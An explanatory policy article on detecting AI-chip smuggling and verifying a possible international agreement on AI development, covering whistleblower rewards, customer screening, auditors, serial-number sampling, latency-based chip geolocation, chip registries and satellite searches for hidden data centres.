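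Buyers can still hide the source of a payment by routing it through a company in another country. If a Chinese customer sends money to a Malaysian company, which then pays the server maker, the seller's bank sees an ordinary Malaysian customer. Chinese investment in a Malaysian data centre is not suspicious in itself. A state can also pay through banks it controls, which would be unlikely to report the payment.

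### Rewards for whistleblowers

Insiders gave some of the earliest warnings about nuclear procurement, and Frits Veerman probably lost his job for giving one. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would protect whistleblowers and have BIS pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. The bill then went to the House.

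PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* summarises the House version, which covers fines above $1 million and lets whistleblowers sue an employer who retaliates. People who are not US citizens could also claim rewards, which matters because many of those best placed to see chips being diverted work in warehouses and data centres in Southeast Asia.

The model is the whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, reports that it has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2010. Three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

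Rewards for tips about illegal chip sales could be just as large, since BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a sale. For the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion and the reward $100 million to $300 million, if BIS could prove the violation and collect the money. Whoever helped set up the replica servers would have had plenty to report, and although the first servers had already shipped by then, a tip could have stopped later orders.

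Grunewald's other example is TSMC, which reportedly made AI chips for Huawei in breach of US controls. The violation became known only when an outside research firm, TechInsights, examined a Huawei chip, by which time millions had shipped. He estimates that an insider who had reported it halfway through could have earned more than $150 million.

He also considers how the scheme might go wrong. Someone might stage a violation to claim a reward, but the conspirators would pay more in fines than they got back. Employees might exaggerate, which the financial regulator guards against by taking reports under oath and banning people who file frivolous ones. He finds it harder to answer the objection that many smugglers are small foreign resellers with no American assets, since BIS may be unable to collect the fines that would fund the rewards.

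The same problem would be worse under an agreement limiting AI development. A government that secretly broke the agreement probably wouldn't pay a fine, so rewards for its engineers would need another source of funding.

### A screening example

As an invented example, suppose sellers receive 5,000 large orders a year, 25 of them illicit. A screen catches 80 per cent of the illicit orders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the legitimate ones.

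The screen catches 20 illicit orders but also flags about 249 of the 4,975 legitimate ones. Only about one in 13 of the roughly 269 flagged orders is illicit, even though the screen correctly clears 95 per cent of legitimate orders, because legitimate orders far outnumber illicit ones.

Now add a second check with the same accuracy, whose mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first.

| Rule for stopping an order | Illicit orders stopped | Legitimate orders stopped | Share of stopped orders that are illicit | Illicit orders missed |
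|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 20 | 249 | 1 in 13 | 5 |
| Both checks flag it | 16 | 12 | More than half | 9 |
| Either check flags it | 24 | 485 | 1 in 21 | 1 |

Requiring both flags cuts the number of orders to investigate from 269 to about 28, but lets four more smugglers through. Acting on either flag misses only one smuggler, but holds up almost 500 honest customers.

Real checks are rarely this independent. Ownership and line-of-business checks both rely heavily on company filings, so a front company with good paperwork passes both, while an honest new cloud company with foreign investors might fail both. The electricity contract is a better second check if the utility confirms it, because the evidence then comes from someone other than the buyer.

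Orders also differ in size. A few schemes account for most of the chips in known and suspected cases, so a screen could stop 16 of the 25 illicit orders and still miss most of the chips.

### Why BIS depends on sellers

The seller meets the buyer first and can ask questions that a BIS officer in Washington can't. But the seller also makes money from the sale, and if the chips are resold, it is liable only if it had "knowledge" of the diversion.

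Under BIS guidance, a seller who can't explain a red flag and ships anyway risks being treated as having known the order was illicit, even without an open admission. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quoted this guidance in a letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked whether Nvidia's audit committee had reviewed the company's customer checks since the Super Micro indictment.

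In practice the threat is weaker. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation, and Grunewald writes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil ones without evidence that the company actually knew. A seller therefore runs a fairly small risk by asking few questions, but may lose the order by asking many, as Leybold often did.

Sales inside the United States get even less scrutiny. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the law is designed to keep chips from leaving the country but does not stop Chinese firms from buying them inside it. He wants Congress to make sellers examine such customers before the goods reach customs. That requirement would have applied to Lenovo's sale to Hao Global, which Lenovo treated as domestic.

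Nvidia's approach seems to have changed this year. In February it was reportedly resisting conditions on its H200 licences that required customer checks (Tahir, 2026, *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms*). By 30 November it was setting up a national-security and intelligence team and imposing new monitoring on cloud companies outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Leybold also changed course after bad publicity.

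BIS has little capacity to spot illicit orders itself. Its budget rose from $191 million in 2025 to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, well short of the $313 million the White House requested. At least $10 million of that budget is for enforcing the limits on who may use AI chips and for what, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough.

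Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, reports that BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year. Visiting the buyer behind each of the 269 flagged orders in the example would use 18 per cent of a year's checks. Salehi (2026), in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, reports that the Commerce Department's auditors found this year that regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

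The Commerce Department is constrained by conflicting duties as well as by money. Chung points out that it has to both promote and control American exports, and officials on the promotion side regularly object to broad restrictions. British officials faced the same conflict over Matrix Churchill and approved its export licences.

### Accredited auditors

One proposal, not yet put into practice, is to have private firms do much of the checking. BIS would accredit auditors, such as accounting or inspection companies, and importers of certain goods would have to hire one. The auditor could verify the buyer before the sale and inspect the chips in person afterwards. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise a firm that failed to carry it out.

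Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That is 840 inspections a year, more than half of what BIS now manages for all controlled products. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 a chip. BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the scheme, and 6 to 14 people to run it, though he calls the staffing figures highly uncertain.

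I worry most about who chooses the auditor. An importer that hires its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) found that a global clothing brand's own auditors did better work and recorded more violations. That finding may not apply to data centres, and in-house auditors can also fail, as the ones MKS sent to Shanghai did when they saw only the false accounts. Having BIS assign the auditor would remove some of the temptation towards leniency.

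### Objections to the checks

Chip companies and their allies say that controls hurt American business. In January 2025 an Nvidia vice-president called the Biden administration's new chip rules a "regulatory morass" (Fortune, 2025). *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) makes a similar case against putting chip controls in this year's defence bill.

Supporters of checks reply that the cost is tiny compared with the price of the chips, and that BIS could limit them to orders above a certain size. I find this only partly convincing. Auditing may cost $2.50 a chip, but that excludes sales lost when a check delays an honest customer, and new companies in Malaysia or Thailand would face more of those delays than Microsoft would.

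Companies may also fear that spy agencies will see whatever they tell BIS. Chung takes this seriously because BIS relies on companies to report problems promptly. He would keep companies' compliance reports away from the intelligence staff and have inspectors general watch for misuse.

Others think the controls will fail whatever sellers do. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that high demand makes smuggling too profitable to stop, and that developers such as DeepSeek keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. But it accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, and supports keeping them alongside other restrictions. Avellar and Grunewald concede that a buyer can evade any single check, but argue that each one adds to the buyer's total costs.

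Chatham House's point about efficiency weakens the case for relying on chip controls to hold China back more than it weakens the case for looking for secret purchases. It still matters for an agreement, because if a forbidden model needs fewer chips each year, a violator can place smaller orders. The order size that triggers a check will then have to fall too.

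## Checking where AI chips are after delivery

After delivery, an inspector can check whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be, instead of guessing what the buyer intends. Nobody can check every chip in a large fleet, so inspectors would have to rely on samples.

### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose a fraction f of the delivered chips is missing. An inspector draws n serial numbers at random from the seller's delivery record and asks to see those chips. Each chip has a 1 − f chance of still being there, so the chance that all n are there is about (1 − f)^n, and the chance of finding at least one missing is about 1 − (1 − f)^n.

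About 37 per cent of the chips Megaspeed had imported were reportedly unaccounted for. If those chips really were missing, checking ten serial numbers at random would have had about a 99 per cent chance of catching the loss, because the chance of all ten chips being present is 0.63^10, or about 0.01. If only 1 per cent were missing, the same check would have had less than a 10 per cent chance of catching it.

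| Share of chips missing | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 460 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |

Checking 300 randomly chosen chips detects a 1 per cent loss about as reliably in a delivery of 3 million as in one of 30,000. But 1 per cent of 3 million is 30,000 chips, enough for a serious cluster, so an inspector should base the sample size on the number of chips that would be dangerous to lose. Detecting a loss of 10,000 chips out of 3 million with 95 per cent confidence takes about 900 random checks.

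The method fails if the operator chooses the sample, since it will choose chips it still has. An inspector who picks machines at random from the racks will also miss any chips that have been removed. The serial numbers have to come from a record that the operator doesn't control. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show what exporters have shipped over time, not what is at a site now. BIS requires inventory logs only from data centres with a special pre-approved status, which must also report twice a year.

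The formula also assumes that the inspector can tell when a chip is missing, but replica servers, like those in the Super Micro case, can hide the loss. If an inspector recognises only one replica in ten, a 37 per cent loss is as hard to find as a 3.7 per cent loss, and a random sample of ten will reveal it about 31 per cent of the time. If the inspector never recognises replicas, a larger sample doesn't help. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines work and to look for tampering with the labels. A stronger test is to switch on the chip and verify its identity using its built-in secret key, but this takes longer than reading a label.

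### Video inspections and return requests

Visits are expensive, and BIS has few people to make them. Video is one substitute. Fixed cameras can monitor the racks continuously, as the IAEA's cameras do with nuclear material, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as medium, below an in-person visit, mainly because AI can now fake a live video feed. An auditor can ask for something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, but a good enough fake might show that too. If laser scanners were also placed around the racks, a cheat would have to fool a second, independent system.

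Another option is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner whose chips were running in China would struggle to get them to Kuala Lumpur in time. Staff there would also handle the chips themselves, which makes a replica harder to pass off.

Avellar and Grunewald give return requests the same high rating as on-site inspections, although nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. They think the disruption would be small, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre, about 0.45 per cent of the AI chips needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare.

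Forty-eight hours is still long enough to fly a chip from southern China to Malaysia, so a smuggler who can get one through customs might satisfy an occasional request, but ten simultaneous requests would be much harder to meet. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and BIS would need a register of who owns each chip, including chips bought through resellers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

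### Timing a chip's replies

A third approach locates a chip by how quickly it answers. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. Every 100 kilometres between the landmark and the chip therefore adds at least one millisecond to the round trip, and a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore, while one just across the strait in Malaysia could reply in a few milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look further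 away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

Honest replies take varying amounts of time because the server's software, its network card and the internet can each delay them. To avoid accusing honest owners, an inspector has to set the time limit above the slowest honest reply. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate in *5G CATS* that each extra millisecond allowed lets a smuggler hide about 100 kilometres of distance. A smuggler with a direct private fibre line could use that extra time to pass off a distant chip as a nearby one with a slow connection.

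One proposal is to build a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that its replies to location checks avoid the owner's equipment. In the proposers' simulations, delays on an ordinary 5G connection varied so much that the check could reliably detect a chip only if it was at least 2,000 kilometres from where it should be. A low-latency version of 5G reduced this to 300 kilometres, which would be enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell which side of the Chinese–Vietnamese border a chip was on. The scheme also needs new chips and a private 5G cell at every site, and nobody has tested it on real hardware.

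Timing over the ordinary internet is much closer to use. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as high and estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A basic version already works on the H100.

But the check can't locate a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so it can't distinguish a chip in a crate from one that a smuggler keeps offline in China. It could not have shown whether Megaspeed's missing chips were in storage. It could still have shown inspectors which serial numbers had never responded, so they could ask for those chips in a return request. For this to work, BIS would need to set a deadline for a chip's first response and treat a missed deadline as a reason to investigate.

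### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia is developing location software that uses the same timing principle, and according to Avellar and Grunewald it will appear first on Blackwell chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia is also imposing monitoring on foreign cloud companies through its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

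Rajaraman and colleagues object that an operator can switch off or remove software of this kind. Making it compulsory partly answers this, because Nvidia can then ask a customer why its chips have stopped reporting. It doesn't help with a buyer who got the chips from a reseller and has no relationship with Nvidia to lose.

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom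 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

In July lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. The defence bill has not yet passed.

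The law's effect would depend on which method the Commerce Department chooses. The bill as drafted allows facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. Company statements are hardly better than the end-user statements that smugglers already falsify.

### When the buyer's government hosts the inspectors

So far the suspect has been a private buyer, usually in a country whose government has no stake in the fraud. Under an agreement limiting AI development, the suspect may be a government, which controls customs, the police and the power grid and can warn a site before inspectors arrive.

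Some of the methods above lose much of their value in that setting. A government could keep chips in a secret hall and still deliver any of them to an embassy within a day, because the chips never left the country. Timing checks are also weak here, because a secret hall 50 kilometres from the declared one changes the signal's round-trip time by half a millisecond, far less than the normal variation.

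A government also has the skills to attack the chip itself. If it extracts the chip's secret key, an ordinary computer in the right place can answer location checks for a chip that is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that existing chips probably couldn't withstand the most capable states, and that more secure ones would take at least two years to develop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for checking a treaty are the least developed. He argues that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, even if the hardware can't prevent it.

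For the next few years, then, inspectors would mostly have to check chips in person. Scher and Thiergart propose random inspections of declared data centres, with security cameras where the operator might move chips between visits. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities.

### A chip registry and opening declarations

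Inspectors also need a list to check chips against. A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture onward. The most detailed plan for one is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Under the draft, tracking would start in the factories that make the processors and their memory, and continue through packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An owner who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't account for a missing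 chip by claiming it had been scrapped. Leaving a cluster off the register would itself be a breach, as Iraq's failure to report imports was.

The registry also has to cover existing chips, so within 120 days each government would declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, giving its location and the chips' serial numbers where available. It would then update this declaration at least every 90 days. One precedent is the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons.

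According to the draft, finding the smallest clusters would likely take longer than declaring them. Its timetable appears below, with Koopmanschap and Barten's description of what an observer could see from outside.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | When inspectors should have found it | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
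| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers, like a hospital's |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Almost none; it is two servers |

Each deadline falls when, or just before, a cluster of that size could exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 operations if it started computing on the day the agreement took effect. These times are shorter than those given earlier for the same limit because Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

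A government's opening declaration can be false, as Iraq's denials were in 1991. Randomly sampling chips from the declared list doesn't solve this, because undeclared chips aren't on it. Inspectors would have to take serial numbers from the manufacturers' sales records and ask the government to account for them. Scher and colleagues think that even a classified project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. The records are least useful for smuggled chips, since they may not show who bought the chips from a reseller.

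### Looking for undeclared sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats searching for hidden data centres and checking declared ones as separate problems, a distinction nuclear inspectors learned to make in Iraq.

Satellites are the obvious tool because using them requires no one's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that they become unreliable for sites below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. This estimate comes from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

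Cooling is a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere near there. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs the kind of cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. For a cluster a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's.

Electricity records have a similar problem. There are hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines have equally steady demand. The suspect government would also probably control the records. A state could also avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

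In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a state more likely to hide a large AI cluster underground or in a disguised factory than underwater. They found that power and cooling would be manageable for an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but repairs would not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about every three hours, and fixing the network often means unplugging a part by hand. Heat from the cluster would rarely show at the surface, but construction would be easier to see because it needs large pressure vessels and one of about 60 cable-laying ships.

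Hidden sites also need builders, technicians and researchers. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite pictures as a supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. These three methods could start almost immediately, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. The nuclear record supports this view, since a defector exposed what inspectors had missed in Iraq.

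A tip is only useful if inspectors can follow it up. In the draft treaty, an Executive Council approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so this article of the treaty, read on its own, would let either country block an inspection of its own territory.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that an agreement should rely mainly on tracking chips rather than on finding data centres. A state can split a large training run among many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would hold 100,000 chips in total, but each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, which seems too little for satellites to detect reliably. Training this way is less efficient, but a government that wanted to cheat could probably afford an extra 30 per cent.

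Most data centres also have nothing to do with advanced AI, and some hold state secrets, so inspecting them all would cause a lot of friction for little gain. Chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory onwards, they need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins.

That one search is the weak point, because tracking new chips doesn't cover chips a government bought before signing, and millions of H100-equivalents have no publicly identified owner. A government that expected an agreement could also stockpile chips beforehand, much as Iraq's centrifuge officials bought early because they thought controls would tighten.

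Another gap is that Nvidia's and TSMC's records would not include chips that China made for itself. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this may not last. He cites estimates that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, by which time production may be less concentrated.

Falling computing needs could weaken these checks the most. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s would need only about 1,000 two years later. They also cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chips' computing per watt. Together, these trends would cut the power needed at a 10-megawatt site to less than half a megawatt in two years, well below what satellites can reliably detect.

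The draft treaty tries to slow this down by restricting research as well as chips. Commenters debated the need for research restrictions in a forum discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. One argued, without much evidence, that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware, whatever happened to the big data centres. Another replied, also without much evidence, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, so limiting chips would slow the algorithms too.

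As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, tracking works better than satellite monitoring, because inspectors can follow a single chip as easily as one in a large cluster. But tracking works only for registered chips. If a few hundred gaming processors ever became enough for a violation, a registry of AI chips would not cover them, and extending it to gaming processors would mean monitoring hardware in ordinary people's homes.
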